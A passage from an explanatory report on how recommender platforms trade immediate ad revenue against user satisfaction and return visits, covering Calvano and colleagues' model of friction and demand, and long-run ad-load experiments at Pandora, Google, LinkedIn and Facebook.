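| Never rises | −1 | Hold: 6.83. Take 4 and lose the user: 4.00 | 6.83 |
| Never rises | 0 | Hold: 6.83. Drop to −1 and hold: 3 + 0.707 × 6.83 = 7.83. Take 4 and lose the user: 4.00 | 7.83 |
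| Never falls | 5 | Hold: 16.97 | 16.97 |
| Never falls | 2 | Hold: 12.12. Climb to 5: 1 + 0.835 × 0.882 × 16.97 = 13.50 | 13.50 |
| Never falls | 0 | Climb to 2, then continue as above: 0.835 × 13.50 = 11.27. Climb to 5 without stopping at 2: 9.84 | 11.27 |

The best policy earns 0, 1 and 0 on the first three visits and 2 on every later visit, while the user's satisfaction rises from 0 to 2, 3 and then 5. This policy is worth 11.27, compared with 4 for showing the item with the highest immediate reward, after which the user never returns.

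The case also shows why the algorithm has to consider intermediate thresholds. A climb straight from 0 to 5 would start with the small step, to 1, and leave the user at the 40% level for an extra visit. It is better to get the user to the 70% level at once and take the small step from there. The order matters less between 2 and 5, where taking the large step first would lower the value at 2 from 13.50 to 13.34.

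Moving the user to the 90% level maximizes both long-run revenue and engagement here. The two goals conflict if that level is harder to reach. If the top threshold were 7 instead of 5, climbing to it from 2 would bring in only 11.44, less than the 12.12 from staying at 2. The platform would then leave the user at the 70% level, even though investing more would increase engagement.

### Why the happiest and unhappiest users get the highest-revenue item

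Calvano and colleagues also prove, without assuming the linear setting, that showing the item with the highest immediate revenue on the next visit is arbitrarily close to optimal if the user's satisfaction is high enough or low enough.

The value of a user never falls as satisfaction rises, but it has an upper limit, because even a user who visited in every period could bring in only so much revenue. It also has a lower limit, so the curve must flatten at both very low and very high satisfaction. There, one good or bad experience hardly changes what the user will be worth later, so the platform loses little by favouring immediate revenue.

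Suppose a user in the worked case has a satisfaction of 20, perhaps built up while the service ran without ads. Satisfaction above 5 brings in no extra visits, so the platform can show seven items earning 4 and one earning 3 while the user's chance of staying remains at 90%. By then satisfaction has fallen to 5, and the platform has to go back to items earning 2.

At the other end, suppose users below −1 still had a 5% chance of staying. A user at −20 would need ten visits with the most pleasant item, each earning nothing, to get back to −1. Visits would be so rare that income from the eleventh would today be worth less than a millionth of its face value. The platform would do better to show the item earning 4 at every visit.

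The result covers only the next item, and the highest-revenue item is sometimes only nearly the best. If a platform kept exploiting very satisfied users, their satisfaction would fall until their experience mattered again. Still, a platform has most reason to invest in users in the middle, who are close enough to a threshold for a few good experiences to change how often they visit.

### Learning without knowing demand

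The planning algorithm needs to know the demand function, but Calvano and colleagues also consider a platform that doesn't know it. N users arrive one at a time, each with an unknown demand function, possibly chosen by an adversary to make the platform do badly. The platform commits to a policy for each user and learns only the total revenue from that user.

In the first case, the platform has three items, one that raises satisfaction by a fixed step, one that lowers it by the same step and one that leaves it unchanged. The best policy moves satisfaction in one direction and then stops, so the platform needs to consider only policies such as "raise twice, then hold" or "lower for ever". A further assumption is that demand is constant below −m and above m, so moving satisfaction much beyond either limit brings no benefit. This leaves about m/K policies. In the worked case, with steps of 2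 and m = 5, there are at most eight.

As with departing bandits, the platform can then treat each policy as one option and each user as one trial. Calvano and colleagues use an existing algorithm called Exp3-IX, which picks options at random and gives more weight to those that have paid well. It still works when payoffs change in ways that no fixed probability distribution describes. If no user can bring in more than U, then with probability at least 1 − δ the regret is at most of order

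U√((Nm/K) log(m/(Kδ))).

Regret per user therefore shrinks towards zero as more users arrive.

With a continuum of items, the platform could stop at any level of satisfaction, and there would be infinitely many policies to test. The algorithm tests only the policies from the three-item case, which change satisfaction in equal steps, so it may overshoot a threshold. In the worked case, the best such policy takes satisfaction to 2, 4 and 6 instead of 2, 3 and 5, and is worth 10.44 instead of 11.27.

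Calvano and colleagues show that this restriction costs at most K − C_E per user. Since the platform can always earn C_R + K by showing its highest-revenue item once, the loss can't be too large a share of the total. Apart from regret of the same order as before, the algorithm earns at least

(C_R + K)/(C_R − C_E + 2K)

of what the best policy would. This fraction is never below one half, and in the worked case it is two thirds. The guarantee is pessimistic for valuable users, because the maximum loss stays the same however much they are worth. The actual loss in the worked case is about 7%.

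Both guarantees compare the algorithm with the best single policy for all users. If half the users would repay investment and half would not, the best single policy may suit neither group, and an algorithm with low regret could still earn far less than a personalised policy. The platform must also see all of one user's revenue before it chooses a policy for the next user, so learning would be very slow on a service that people use for years.

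### How far real users fit the model

In the linear setting, revenue and satisfaction trade off at one fixed rate. *Adaptive Ad Load Design for Sponsored Search Markets* (2026) reports an experiment in an Android app store that suggests the rate can vary. Showing six ads per search instead of one raised revenue per user by 43%, but reduced conversions by up to 5% and daily engagement by up to 2.2%. The trade-off between revenue and conversions varied by query and over time. Searches per user rose by up to 3%, probably because people had to search more to find the apps they wanted. A platform that counted searches as use would see demand rise as satisfaction fell, which cannot happen in the model.

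Some of the results hold even if revenue and satisfaction don't trade off at a fixed rate. If each extra unit of revenue reduces satisfaction by more than the last, satisfaction still moves in one direction, because a user who starts out more satisfied never ends the next visit less satisfied than one who started lower. But a large step then gives up disproportionately more than a small one, so the platform may prefer several moderate steps. The dynamic programme relies on full steps, so it might not find the best policy.

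Additive memory is harder to defend. It keeps a running total, so a bad experience five years ago counts as much as one yesterday, and a user who leaves angry is just as angry a year later. *Advantage Amplification in Slowly Evolving Latent-State Environments* (2019) also has a single satisfaction variable, but gives older recommendations less weight. Advertising researchers have long done something similar. In Nerlove and Arrow's model, which *Assessing the effect of advertising expenditures upon sales* (2018) describes as a standard in quantitative marketing, a company's goodwill rises with its spending on advertising and falls as people forget.

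*Towards Psychologically-Grounded Dynamic Preference Models* (2022) reviews evidence for *hedonic adaptation*, the tendency of happiness to return to a baseline after a change. The best-known evidence comes from lottery winners and people with paraplegia, whose happiness seemed to change little in the long run after major life events. The experiments closest to recommendation are much smaller. In one, three 15-second viewings of a painting lowered people's happiness with it by about 12 points out of 100. Such short studies can't show how fast someone's opinion of an app declines over months.

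Fading memory would change what the platform does, because the platform would have to keep giving up revenue to maintain satisfaction instead of investing in it once. Suppose that in the worked case the user lost a tenth of their satisfaction between visits. Holding satisfaction at 5 would require an experience value of 0.5 on every visit, leaving revenue of 1.5 per visit, while holding it at 2 would leave 1.8. Starting from 2, climbing to 5 would be worth about 9.8 and staying at 2 about 10.9. The platform would therefore stay at the 70% level, whereas with perfect memory it would have gone on to 90%.

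Calvano and colleagues say that their results extend to other ways of adding up experiences, such as an average or a discounted sum. Their discounted sum multiplies the nth experience by the nth power of a number below 1, so the oldest experiences count most. That might suit a user whose first impressions last, but for a user who forgets, the oldest experiences should count least. Calvano and colleagues also allow the chance of return to depend on how long the user has been away, which would let dissatisfaction fade during an absence.

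A single satisfaction score also can't distinguish a user who dislikes a service from one who has had enough of it. *Learning to Suggest Breaks* adds a second hidden variable, interest, which declines with extended use, so a user can be pleased with the recommendations and still need a rest. The fatigue in Cao and colleagues' model causes a related problem, because an item's experience value isn't fixed if users tire of it with repetition. *Rebounding Bandits for Modeling Satiation Effects* (2020) models this effect and finds that it makes planning much harder, because the number of possible states grows exponentially with the length of the plan, even when the platform knows exactly how enjoyment falls and recovers.

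Calvano and colleagues allow satisfaction to have several dimensions. The discounting result still holds in that case because it depends only on the probability of a visit in each state. Their algorithm, however, moves users up and down a line of thresholds, and they do not spell out a version for several dimensions.

Satisfaction may affect how much the platform earns from a visit as well as when the visit happens. *Preferences Evolve And So Should Your Bandits* (2023) cites work at Google by Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, who found that the quality of the ads people had seen changed how willing they were to click on later ones. In Calvano and colleagues' model, an ad earns the same whether the user is satisfied or irritated. If irritated users click less, the platform has a reason to invest in satisfaction that the model doesn't include.

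The demand function may be the hardest part to get right. In the worked case, the platform should move the user from 2 to 5 if the chance of staying at the top level is 0.9, but not if it is 0.8. The break-even point is about 0.84, so a fairly small error in estimating this chance would lead the platform to choose the wrong policy.

On platforms that match people with each other or with jobs, the number of matches a user has had is a convenient measure of their experience. *Beyond Match Maximization and Fairness* (2026) uses regression on past data to estimate how a user's chance of staying depends on their characteristics and total matches, then ranks candidates by how much they would raise that chance for both sides. The running total of matches is another example of additive memory, and the model assumes that users who leave never return.

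*Not All Matches Are Equally Valuable* (2026) tested a simpler rule on a working job-matching platform, adjusting the ranking for users who had recently had few matches and so seemed likely to leave. Fewer users left than under the ordinary ranking, but the difference was statistically inconclusive. If an online experiment cannot settle whether more matches keep people on the platform, estimating a whole demand function and its thresholds will take far more data.

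## Why a platform may treat users better when lost users rarely return

Friction is the proportion c by which the chance of a visit falls once a user has left. It always costs the platform money, because longer absences delay income. But in the model of Calvano and colleagues, it can also lead the platform to keep its users happier. The platform loses little by disappointing users who soon return by themselves, but it has more reason to stop users from leaving if they rarely come back.

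### Where friction comes from

The friction that keeps lost users from returning depends on why people use a service as well as on how it is designed. Calvano and colleagues suggest that a social network people need for work may have less friction than one they use for fun, because their jobs bring them back. Competition also adds friction, because a user who leaves for a more addictive app is less likely to return.

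Video streaming services regain many of the subscribers they lose. *A Case for Rethinking Churn*, a blog post by the subscription-tracking company Antenna, reports that streaming services gained about 169 million sign-ups between September 2023 and August 2024. Some 57 million of these, or 34%, were people rejoining a service they had cancelled in the previous 12 months. In August 2024, cancellations were 5.2% of subscriptions, or 3.5% after subtracting people who rejoined that month.

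Earlier Antenna data, reported by The Current, show that about 23% of people who cancelled a US service had returned within three months, 32% within six, 37% within nine and 41% within a year. The share of those still away who returned in each three-month period therefore fell from 23% to 12%, 7% and then 6%. Either returning gets harder the longer people stay away, or the people most likely to return do so first.

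These figures give a rough estimate of friction. A 23% return rate over three months is about 8% a month, while about 95% of subscribers stay each month. If people who cancelled were as satisfied as those who stayed, friction would be about 0.9. The people who cancelled were probably less satisfied, so the true figure is likely lower.

### What a regular user is worth

Suppose a platform earns 1 per visit and keeps satisfaction constant, so demand stays at f. By the formulas in the previous section, the user is worth 1 + gf/(1 − g) without friction and 1/(1 − gf) with full friction (c = 1). With g = 0.9, the values are as follows.

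| Demand, f | Value without friction | Value with full friction |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.3 | 3.70 | 1.37 |
| 0.6 | 6.40 | 2.17 |
| 0.8 | 8.20 | 3.57 |
| 0.9 | 9.10 | 5.26 |
| 0.99 | 9.91 | 9.17 |
| 1 | 10.00 | 10.00 |

Friction makes no difference to a user who never comes back or to one who never leaves. For users in between, it lowers their value to the platform and changes how much the platform gains by raising demand. Without friction, raising demand by ten percentage points is always worth 0.90. With full friction, going from 80% to 90% is worth 1.69, while going from 30% to 40% is worth only 0.19. A user with a 30% chance of staying will soon be gone even after a small improvement, but one with an 80% chance makes five visits on average, and raising that chance to 90% doubles the number of visits.

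Full friction makes a small increase in demand worth more when f is above 1/(1 + √(1 − g)). This threshold is 0.76 for g = 0.9 and 0.91 for g = 0.99, so full friction strengthens a very patient platform's incentive to raise demand only for users who already visit almost every period.

### An example in which friction changes the platform's choice

Calvano and colleagues give an example with three levels of demand. Users stop visiting if their satisfaction is below a threshold *a*, visit with probability 0.6 if it is between *a* and a higher threshold *b*, and visit with probability 0.99 if it is *b* or more. Item *i* earns 1 + *i* and changes satisfaction by −*i*, where *i* ranges from −*b* to *b*. The discount factor is again 0.9. The effect appears for suitable thresholds, such as *a* = 0 and *b* = 3.8.

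A new user's satisfaction starts at zero, and the best policy must be one of three. The platform can hold satisfaction at zero and earn 1 per visit. It can first show an item that loses 2.8 and raises satisfaction to 3.8, then earn 1 on every later visit. Or it can immediately show the item that earns 4.8, after which the user never returns.

| Policy | No friction | Friction of 0.5 | Full friction |
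|---|---|---|---|
| Hold satisfaction at 0 | 6.40 | 5.07 | 2.17 |
| Invest, then hold at 3.8 | 6.11 | 6.04 | 5.37 |
| Exploit at once | 4.80 | 4.80 | 4.80 |

The platform invests with full friction but holds satisfaction at zero without it, because investing costs 3.8 compared with holding, and the gain from higher demand is 7.00 with full friction but only 3.51 without. With full friction, the platform earns less overall, 5.37 instead of 6.40, but the user is more satisfied from the second visit on. Partial friction can be enough, since the platform in this example switches to investing once c exceeds about 0.14.

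Friction always reduces revenue, so a platform has good reason to lower it, for example by sending reminders to users who have drifted away. In this example, lowering friction would also make it profitable to satisfy those users less.

### Whether users also visit more

With full friction, the user in the example visits about 100 times on average and then leaves for good. Without friction, the user visits 60% of the time indefinitely. Full friction therefore produces more engagement over a short period but less over a long one.

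Calvano and colleagues find that over the first 100 periods, the user with full friction makes 63.4 visits on average and the user without friction makes 60.4. From about period 112, the user without friction has made more visits in total. By period 200, the totals are about 120 visits without friction and 87 with full friction. If each period is a day, a company that judged engagement by a three-month test could therefore reach the opposite conclusion from one that followed the same users for a year.

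If users benefit equally from each visit, whether they are better off with full friction or none depends on how patient they are. Calvano and colleagues show that users with a discount factor below 0.98 are better off with full friction. Above a break-even point of about 0.985, users would prefer the service with no friction, even though it satisfies them less.

The evidence for the effect is stronger with partial friction. With c = 0.5, the platform still invests, and users who stop visiting have roughly an even chance of returning in each period. Users end up visiting about 98% of the time, compared with 60% without friction, so they are more satisfied and more engaged over any time horizon.

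### Modified demand elasticity

Economists use *elasticity* to describe how strongly demand responds to a change in price. Calvano and colleagues adapt the idea to satisfaction. Their *modified demand elasticity* is the derivative of log F(x), where F is the modified demand function from the previous section. It is the proportional change in the platform's effective discount factor, gF, for each unit of satisfaction. Writing f′ for the slope of the demand function, it simplifies to

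(f′/f) × (1 − g)/(1 − g + g(1 − c)f).

The first part is the proportional change in demand. The second part accounts for users who return. It equals 1 with full friction and 0.11 without friction when g and f are both 0.9, because without friction most lost visits would only be delayed.

For a platform that earns 1 per visit and holds satisfaction constant, the value of one more unit of satisfaction is the product of three factors:

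[1/(1 − gF)]² × gF × modified demand elasticity.

The first factor is the square of the user's value, and the second is the effective discount factor. Friction lowers both, so it can strengthen the incentive to satisfy users only by raising the third factor, the elasticity. With g = 0.9, going from no friction to full friction multiplies each factor by the amount shown here.

| Factor | At f = 0.5 | At f = 0.9 |
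|---|---|---|
| User's value, squared | 0.11 | 0.33 |
| Effective discount factor | 0.55 | 0.91 |
| Modified demand elasticity | 5.50 | 9.10 |
| Value of more satisfaction (product) | 0.33 | 2.77 |

At 50% demand, the fall in the user's value outweighs the rise in elasticity, so the platform has only a third as much reason to invest. At 90% demand, it has almost three times as much reason to invest.

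Less extreme changes in friction follow a similar rule. If the platform adjusts satisfaction once and then holds it, a little more friction strengthens the incentive to invest when demand f is above 1/(2 − gc). With g = 0.9, this threshold rises from 50% at no friction to 91% near full friction. The incentive can therefore rise and then fall as friction increases. For a user at 70% demand, one more percentage point of demand is worth 0.090 without friction, 0.107 at a friction of about 0.63 and 0.066 with full friction.

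### When the effect fails

Friction can also make a platform treat users worse. Suppose that the two upper levels of demand are 30% and 60% instead of 60% and 99%, and that the higher threshold is at 2. Without friction, investing yields 4.40, holding 3.70 and exploiting 3.00, so the platform invests. With full friction, even a satisfied user would not stay long enough for the platform to recover its investment. The figures become 0.17, 1.37 and 3.00, so the platform exploits the user at once.

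High demand is not enough if satisfying users costs too much. In the 60% and 99% example, the platform holds satisfaction steady without friction and invests in it with full friction only if b is between about 3.51 and 4.09. Below that range, it invests in both cases. If b were 4.5, it would hold satisfaction steady without friction, for 6.40, but exploit the user immediately with full friction, for 5.50. The range is narrow partly because raising b in this example also raises what the harshest item earns. If that item earned less, the upper limit could be as high as 7.

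Calvano and colleagues prove that two conditions are enough for some choice of thresholds to produce the effect. Let p₁ and p₂ be the lower and higher levels of demand. First, the step up must be worth more with full friction than without it:

1/(1 − gp₂) − 1/(1 − gp₁) > g(p₂ − p₁)/(1 − g).

Second, p₂ − p₁ must be smaller than both (1 − g)/(g(1 − gp₁)) and (1 − g)/(2g(1 − gp₂)). This keeps the investment small enough that the platform does not gain by exploiting the user immediately.

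Levels of 85% and 95% meet both conditions when g = 0.9. The original levels of 60% and 99% fail the second condition, because their gap is 0.39 and the condition allows at most 0.24. The effect still appears at those levels, so the conditions are sufficient but not necessary.

### When a user is valuable enough to keep satisfied

Calvano and colleagues also look for a general condition under which maximising revenue requires a platform to keep a user satisfied. Choose a level of satisfaction x\* and a small fraction δ, such as 10%. Their theorem concerns users from whom the best policy would earn at least

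constant × log(1/g)/(δ × modified demand elasticity at x\*).

For such a user, any policy that leaves satisfaction at or below x\* in at least a fraction δ of visits earns the platform less than it could get. If δ is 10%, the best policy must keep the user's satisfaction above x\* in more than 90% of visits over the long run.

The proof compares a policy that neglects the user with one that first raises satisfaction by a fixed amount and then shows the same items as the first policy. Under the second policy, the user is more satisfied at every later visit and so returns sooner. The platform gives up the same amount to raise satisfaction however valuable the user is, but its gain grows with the user's value, so the second policy is better when the user is valuable enough.

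A user must be worth a certain amount to the platform to justify better treatment, and that amount is lower when demand responds strongly to satisfaction. Friction makes demand more responsive, which lowers the amount required, but it also makes the user worth less, which makes even the lower amount harder to reach.

A user who falls short of the required value may still get good treatment. In the example with full friction, demand is flat between 0 and 3.8, so the elasticity there is zero and no finite value would be enough. The platform still raises satisfaction to 3.8 to reach the next step in demand. Calvano and colleagues also prove a more general version that compares demand at x\* with demand at a higher level, which suits stepped demand better. But their proof assumes that demand never falls to zero, and in this example it does.

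The theorem would be hard to apply to a real platform. Its constant depends on the revenue and experience values of the available items. The guarantee also counts visits instead of days, so a user who is dissatisfied at only one visit in twenty may have stayed away for months before that visit.

### Hard to return is different from hard to leave

Friction makes it harder for users to come back, and is different from obstacles to leaving, which can have the opposite effect on the platform's incentives. Farrell and Klemperer (2007) describe how *switching costs* and *network effects* lock customers in to a supplier. For example, a user might have to move years of photos to another service (a switching cost), or all of their friends might be on the old one (a network effect).

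In the model, obstacles to leaving raise the chance that dissatisfied users stay. In the 60% and 99% example with full friction, users below zero leave at once. If tedious cancellation makes them stay with probability 0.6 instead, the platform can earn 4.8 per visit for an average of 2.5 visits, which is worth 10.43 after discounting. Investing is still worth 5.37, so the platform exploits the user.

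Competition can give customers back some of what firms gain from lock-in. Firms may charge locked-in customers more, but they may also cut prices to attract new ones. Economists long thought that the higher prices usually outweighed the discounts, though some later research disputes this.

US regulators have tried to make leaving easier. The Federal Trade Commission's 2024 "click-to-cancel" rule would have required companies to make cancelling a subscription no harder than signing up. Jones Day's *FTC Revives Click-to-Cancel Rule* (2026) explains that a federal appeals court threw the rule out because the agency had not completed a required economic analysis. The agency restarted the process on 11 March 2026, but according to Regulatory Oversight's *FTC Revives Negative Option Rulemaking* (2026), the agency published no draft text and asked whether a new rule was needed.

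The same feature can make it hard both to leave a platform and to return. If cancelling means losing a playlist or an old discounted price, a former user has less to come back to, but a current user has more reason to put up with poor service. Calvano and colleagues keep the demand function fixed when they change friction, so they leave out users who stay because they know returning would be hard. If many users think ahead in this way, more friction could weaken the platform's incentive to satisfy them.

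### When competing apps create the friction

Calvano and colleagues illustrate competition with a hypothetical version of Instagram, in which the user's state is their interest in the app. A user with interest between 0 and 6 opens the app on 60% of days, which they call healthy use. A user with interest of 6 or more opens it on 90% of days and counts as addicted. Items have the same trade-off as before, the discount factor is 0.95, and there is no friction at first. Keeping interest at zero is worth 12.4 to Instagram and raising it to 6 is worth 12.1, so Instagram keeps interest at zero and the user continues to open the app on 60% of days.

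Instagram's competitors then become more addictive. Someone who skips Instagram for a day may get absorbed in another app, so the chance that they return the next day falls by half. Raising the user's interest is now worth 10.7, compared with 9.4 for keeping it at zero. Instagram therefore gives up revenue to raise interest, perhaps by showing fewer ads, and the user eventually opens it on about 82% of days. The outcome is the same if the competitors' changes also discourage people from opening the competing apps, as long as this raises Instagram's own retention by no more than five percentage points.

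Instagram earns less than before but gets more use, even though its competitors have not improved. It is much less clear than in the earlier example that the user benefits, because the higher state here means addiction rather than enthusiasm for the app. The competitors also never react to what Instagram does. Calvano and colleagues do not determine when friction has this effect if several apps all choose their policies.

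*Addictive Platforms* (Ichihashi and Kim, 2022) models platforms that do react to one another, but it leaves out repeated visits and friction. Each platform earns money from the time people spend on it and chooses how addictive to be. A more addictive service is less worthwhile to join, but people who join want to spend more time on it.

Suppose a user has four hours to divide between two equally addictive apps and gives each two hours. In one version of the model, the benefit from an app depends on the time spent on it minus its addictiveness, with each extra hour adding less than the one before. If one app raises its addictiveness by one hour, the user gets the most benefit by giving it 2.5 hours and the other 1.5. If the second app does the same, the user returns to two hours on each but benefits less from both than at the start.

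More competition makes services more addictive and leaves users worse off when their time is scarce, but it helps them when they have time to spare. A monopolist can make its service so addictive that it is barely worth joining, whereas a platform with rivals has to offer users a better deal because they can do without it. Ichihashi and Kim also find that limiting the time users can spend on platforms may leave users better off, because it can reduce what a platform gains by being addictive.

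Other models also find that competition helps users less than one might expect. In *Competition, Alignment, and Equilibria in Digital Marketplaces* (2022), two platforms compete for users through their learning algorithms. Users are guaranteed only service at least as good as the best a platform could provide if it learned from a single user, which may fall short of the best the two platforms could provide. *Toward User-Centered Agentic Recommendation* (2026) considers users who can choose among several platforms' recommendations. A wider choice may offer them better items, but platforms can report their items' value strategically, and the resulting bad choices can cancel out the benefit.

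## What experiments show when platforms vary the amount of advertising

In the models so far, users come back less often when a platform treats them worse, but the models don't show how much less. A platform can measure this by showing more ads to a random sample of users and counting how often they come back. Economists treat *ad load*, the amount of advertising per hour, page or session, as the price of a free service, because users give their attention instead of money.

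Most tests of this kind are short, but a few have run for months or years. On music and social media services, people who get more ads use the service slightly less, and the full effect can take more than a year to appear. Search engines are a partial exception, because an ad there may be what the user was looking for.

### Twenty-one months at Pandora

Pandora is an American internet radio service that plays ads between songs. *Measuring Consumer Sensitivity to Audio Advertising* (Goli, Huang and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment there with almost 35 million listeners. Pandora randomly assigned each listener to a group and kept them in it from June 2014 to April 2016. A control group heard the usual number of ads. Nine smaller groups each heard a different combination of ad breaks per hour (three, four or six) and average ads per break (one, one and a half or two).

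Pandora sometimes had no suitable ad to play, so listeners did not hear every scheduled ad. It changed the schedule only in its mobile app, which accounted for about 80% of listening. The group with the fewest ads heard 2.7 an hour, the control group 3.6 and the group with the most 5.0.

In the final month, each extra ad per hour reduced total listening by 2.1% and the number of days on which people listened by 1.9%. The relationship was nearly linear. The group with the most ads listened 2.9% less than the control group, and the group with the fewest listened 1.8% more.

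One extra ad per hour was about 28% more advertising than the control group heard, so a 1% increase in ad load reduced listening by about 0.075% (an elasticity of −0.075). In the first month or two, the elasticity was about a third as large, between −0.02 and −0.025. The effect grew for 12 to 15 months before levelling off, so a one-month test would have missed about two-thirds of it. Goli and colleagues suggest that listeners needed time to notice the change and form new habits.

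Of the lost hours, 42% came from people listening on fewer days and 40% from people who did not listen at all that month. Only about 18% came from shorter listening on the days when people used Pandora, so few listeners reacted by switching off in the middle of a session. This fits the model of Calvano and colleagues, in which a bad experience affects whether a user makes the next visit rather than how long the current one lasts.

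How Pandora grouped the ads had little effect on listening. One two-ad break per hour reduced listening days by 3.7%, while two one-ad breaks reduced them by 3.3%. The difference in total listening hours between the two schedules was too small to distinguish from chance.

### Some listeners leave and others pay

Listeners could also pay $4.99 a month for a version without ads. Each extra ad per hour raised the share of listeners who were paying at the end of the experiment by 0.145 percentage points, and the share who had stopped listening for at least two months by 0.34 points. More than two people left for each one who subscribed. The new subscriptions were worth about 0.7 cents a month, averaged over all listeners.

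The balance between leaving and subscribing depended on age. Among people aged 18 to 24, an extra ad per hour made 0.33% leave and 0.09% subscribe. Among those aged 55 and over, it made 0.22% leave and 0.21% subscribe. A platform could therefore earn more by playing extra ads to the people most likely to pay to avoid them.

In *Personalized Versioning*, Goli, Reiley and Zhang examine this idea with a second Pandora experiment, which covered more than seven million listeners for 18 months from mid-2016. Each extra ad per hour reduced total listening by about 1%, half as much as in the first experiment, and raised the number of subscribers by about 5%. Subscriptions settled at their new level within six months, but listening took more than a year. A six-month test would therefore have measured the whole gain in subscriptions but only part of the loss in listening.

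The researchers trained a model on half of the listeners to predict how each person would respond to each of seven ad levels. They then chose levels for the other half that would maximise subscription profit without changing the total number of ads. Pandora never used this policy, so the researchers estimated its effect from the listeners whose level in the experiment happened to match the policy's choice, weighting them to represent everyone.

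Subscription profit was 7% higher than under the usual schedule, and advertising profit did not fall. Pandora would have had to play 22% more ads to gain as many subscribers with one ad level for everyone.

The policy lowered listeners' average benefit by an estimated 2%, although 41% of them were better off. Younger people and those in poorer areas were more likely to get fewer ads, while the losses were largest among older people and those in richer areas. The profit figure comes from what listeners did in the experiment, but the benefit figure also depends on the researchers' model of how people choose between free listening, paying and leaving. If that model is roughly right, a platform can increase revenue without showing more ads in total, while leaving its users worse off on average.

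### Why ordinary usage data mislead

Pandora already had records of how many ads each person heard and how much they listened. Goli and colleagues used only the records of the 18 million people in the control group to test whether such data could have replaced the first experiment.

| Method | Effect of one more ad per hour on total listening | Effect on listening days |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment | −2.1% | −1.9% |
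| Simple comparison between listeners | −3.5% | −1.1% |
| Comparison adjusted for age, postcode and past use | −6.3% | −4.2% |
| Comparison based on advertisers' demand for different ages and areas | −11.5% | −8.9% |

The more sophisticated methods did worse. One likely reason is that advertisers limit how often the same person hears an ad. Someone who listens all day uses up the available ads, so heavy listening lowers ad load. In the data, this looks as if a low ad load causes heavy listening.

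Some estimates even had the wrong sign. The experiment showed that more ads led to more subscriptions, but the records suggested that they led to fewer. The mistaken result would have been easy to believe, since people who hear too many ads might never form the habit of using a service and so never want to pay for it. A simple comparison also wrongly suggested that two-ad breaks made people listen more.

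Goli and colleagues cite an older study of television viewing data in which a 10% cut in advertising time could raise the audience by 25%, an elasticity about 33 times Pandora's. Television viewers may well be more sensitive to advertising because they can change channel during a break, but without an experiment it is hard to say how much of the gap is real.

### Users who stay but stop clicking

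People can also react to bad ads by ignoring later ones, which reduces revenue for any service that charges advertisers per click. Google's researchers call this *ads blindness* and call the opposite, a growing willingness to click, *ads sightedness*.

It is difficult to measure whether seeing more ads teaches users to ignore them. Suppose one group sees more ads than another for three months and clicks on a smaller share of them. The users may have learned to ignore ads, or the extra ads may be less relevant. *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, by Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, explains how Google separates these two explanations. After the three months, it shows both groups the same ads. Any remaining difference in clicking must come from what the users learned earlier.

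That method gives an answer only at the end. To follow users' learning as it happens, Google adds a third group, picked afresh each day, that sees the larger number of ads for that day only. Each day, Google compares this group with the users who have seen the larger number for weeks. Both groups see the same number of ads that day, so the difference between them again shows what users have learned from the longer exposure.

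In ten tests of this kind, users' willingness to click gradually settled at a new level. *Focus on the Long-Term* (Hohnhold and O'Brien, 2015) reports that whether it rose or fell depended on the quality of the ads people had already seen or clicked on, including the pages the ads led to. As a result, Google in 2011 changed the auction that selects search ads to account for each ad's long-run effect on users. It also cut the ad load on mobile search by about half over two years, and according to the paper this reduction was good for both users and the business.

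These experiments measured clicks on ads, not whether people stopped using Google. Someone who has learned to skip the ads may still be happy with the search results.

Yan, Tiwana and colleagues (2019) used a similar design in *Measuring Long-term Impact of Ads on LinkedIn Feed*. They varied the minimum gap between ads in the mobile feed from three to nine posts, where the usual gap was six. Each setting had about a million members who kept it for three months, and a much larger group who saw it only occasionally.

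In LinkedIn's experiment, showing more ads increased revenue but reduced both the click rate on ads and members' interactions with ordinary posts. The effects that built up over time were much smaller than the immediate ones, whereas at Pandora the later effect on listening was about twice the initial one. LinkedIn's experiment may have been too short to show the full effect, since most of the long-run changes were still growing after three months.

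Members who used LinkedIn every day adapted quickly, while less active members took longer and changed more in the end. There was a long-run effect on the number of people interacting with posts, but not on the total number of interactions, because the most active members account for most of that total. A platform that tracks only total activity could therefore miss the gradual loss of its occasional users.

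### Facebook with and without ads

Since 2013, Facebook has shown almost no ads to a random group of about 0.5% of users, starting the day they sign up. Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2024), in *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads*, surveyed 53,166 people in 13 countries in 2022, some from this group and some who saw ads as usual. Those who saw ads as usual had spent 9.4% less time on Facebook in the previous week than those who saw almost none.

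The survey also offered each person a sum, between $5 and $100 in the US, to give up Facebook for a month. A small share of the offers were real, so people had a reason to answer honestly. The median user with ads wanted $31.04 and the median user without them wanted $31.95. This difference could be due to chance, but the researchers would probably have detected a gap of more than $3.18.

People who use Facebook therefore seem to value it about equally with or without ads. The drop in time spent on Facebook when ads are shown may not reflect annoyance, because some users leave to visit an advertiser's site. But the survey reached only people who had used Facebook in the past month, so it would have missed those who disliked ads enough to have already left. Five of the seven authors worked at Meta during the research.

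Researchers can also run such a test without the company's help. In *Social Media Advertising Loads as Prices*, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2026) recruited 1,810 American Facebook users to install a browser extension that could hide or replace ads. Hiding ads cut the ad load by 82% over six weeks. Users whose ads were hidden spent about 6% more time on Facebook and saw 9% more posts and comments, and the effects were similar after 19 weeks.

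The implied elasticity of time is −0.07, very close to Pandora's long-run figure. The estimate is imprecise, and the 6% increase in time is not statistically significant in the main analysis. An analysis that gives less weight to extreme values shows a clearer effect and an elasticity of −0.16. The extension worked only on desktop computers, but Facebook's own experiment also covered phones and implies a similar elasticity of about −0.09.

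Goodman, Henry de Frahan and colleagues (2025), in *Consumer Demand and Market Competition with Time-Intensive Goods*, also find that Facebook and Instagram users have low sensitivity to ads, using Facebook's experiment and one other. The team includes economists at the consultancy Compass Lexecon. According to the Becker Friedman Institute's *Time-Based Competition Defines Digital Markets* (2026), Meta used the same theory of how people divide their time to defeat the US government's claim that it competes only with Snapchat.

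### When ads are useful

The browser experiment also tested whether it matters which ads people see. For some users, the extension replaced each ad with one that Facebook had chosen for somebody else, leaving the number and position of the ads unchanged. This had no clear effect on use in the first six weeks, but over 19 weeks, time on Facebook and the number of posts and comments viewed both fell by 13%.

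Showing people irrelevant ads thus changed their use more than removing most of the ads did. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues suggest that users realised only gradually that the service had got worse. The fall in use, like the effect of hiding ads, is less certain under a stricter statistical test. It passes that test only when extreme values get less weight. Neither change affected how much money people wanted to give up Facebook for four weeks.

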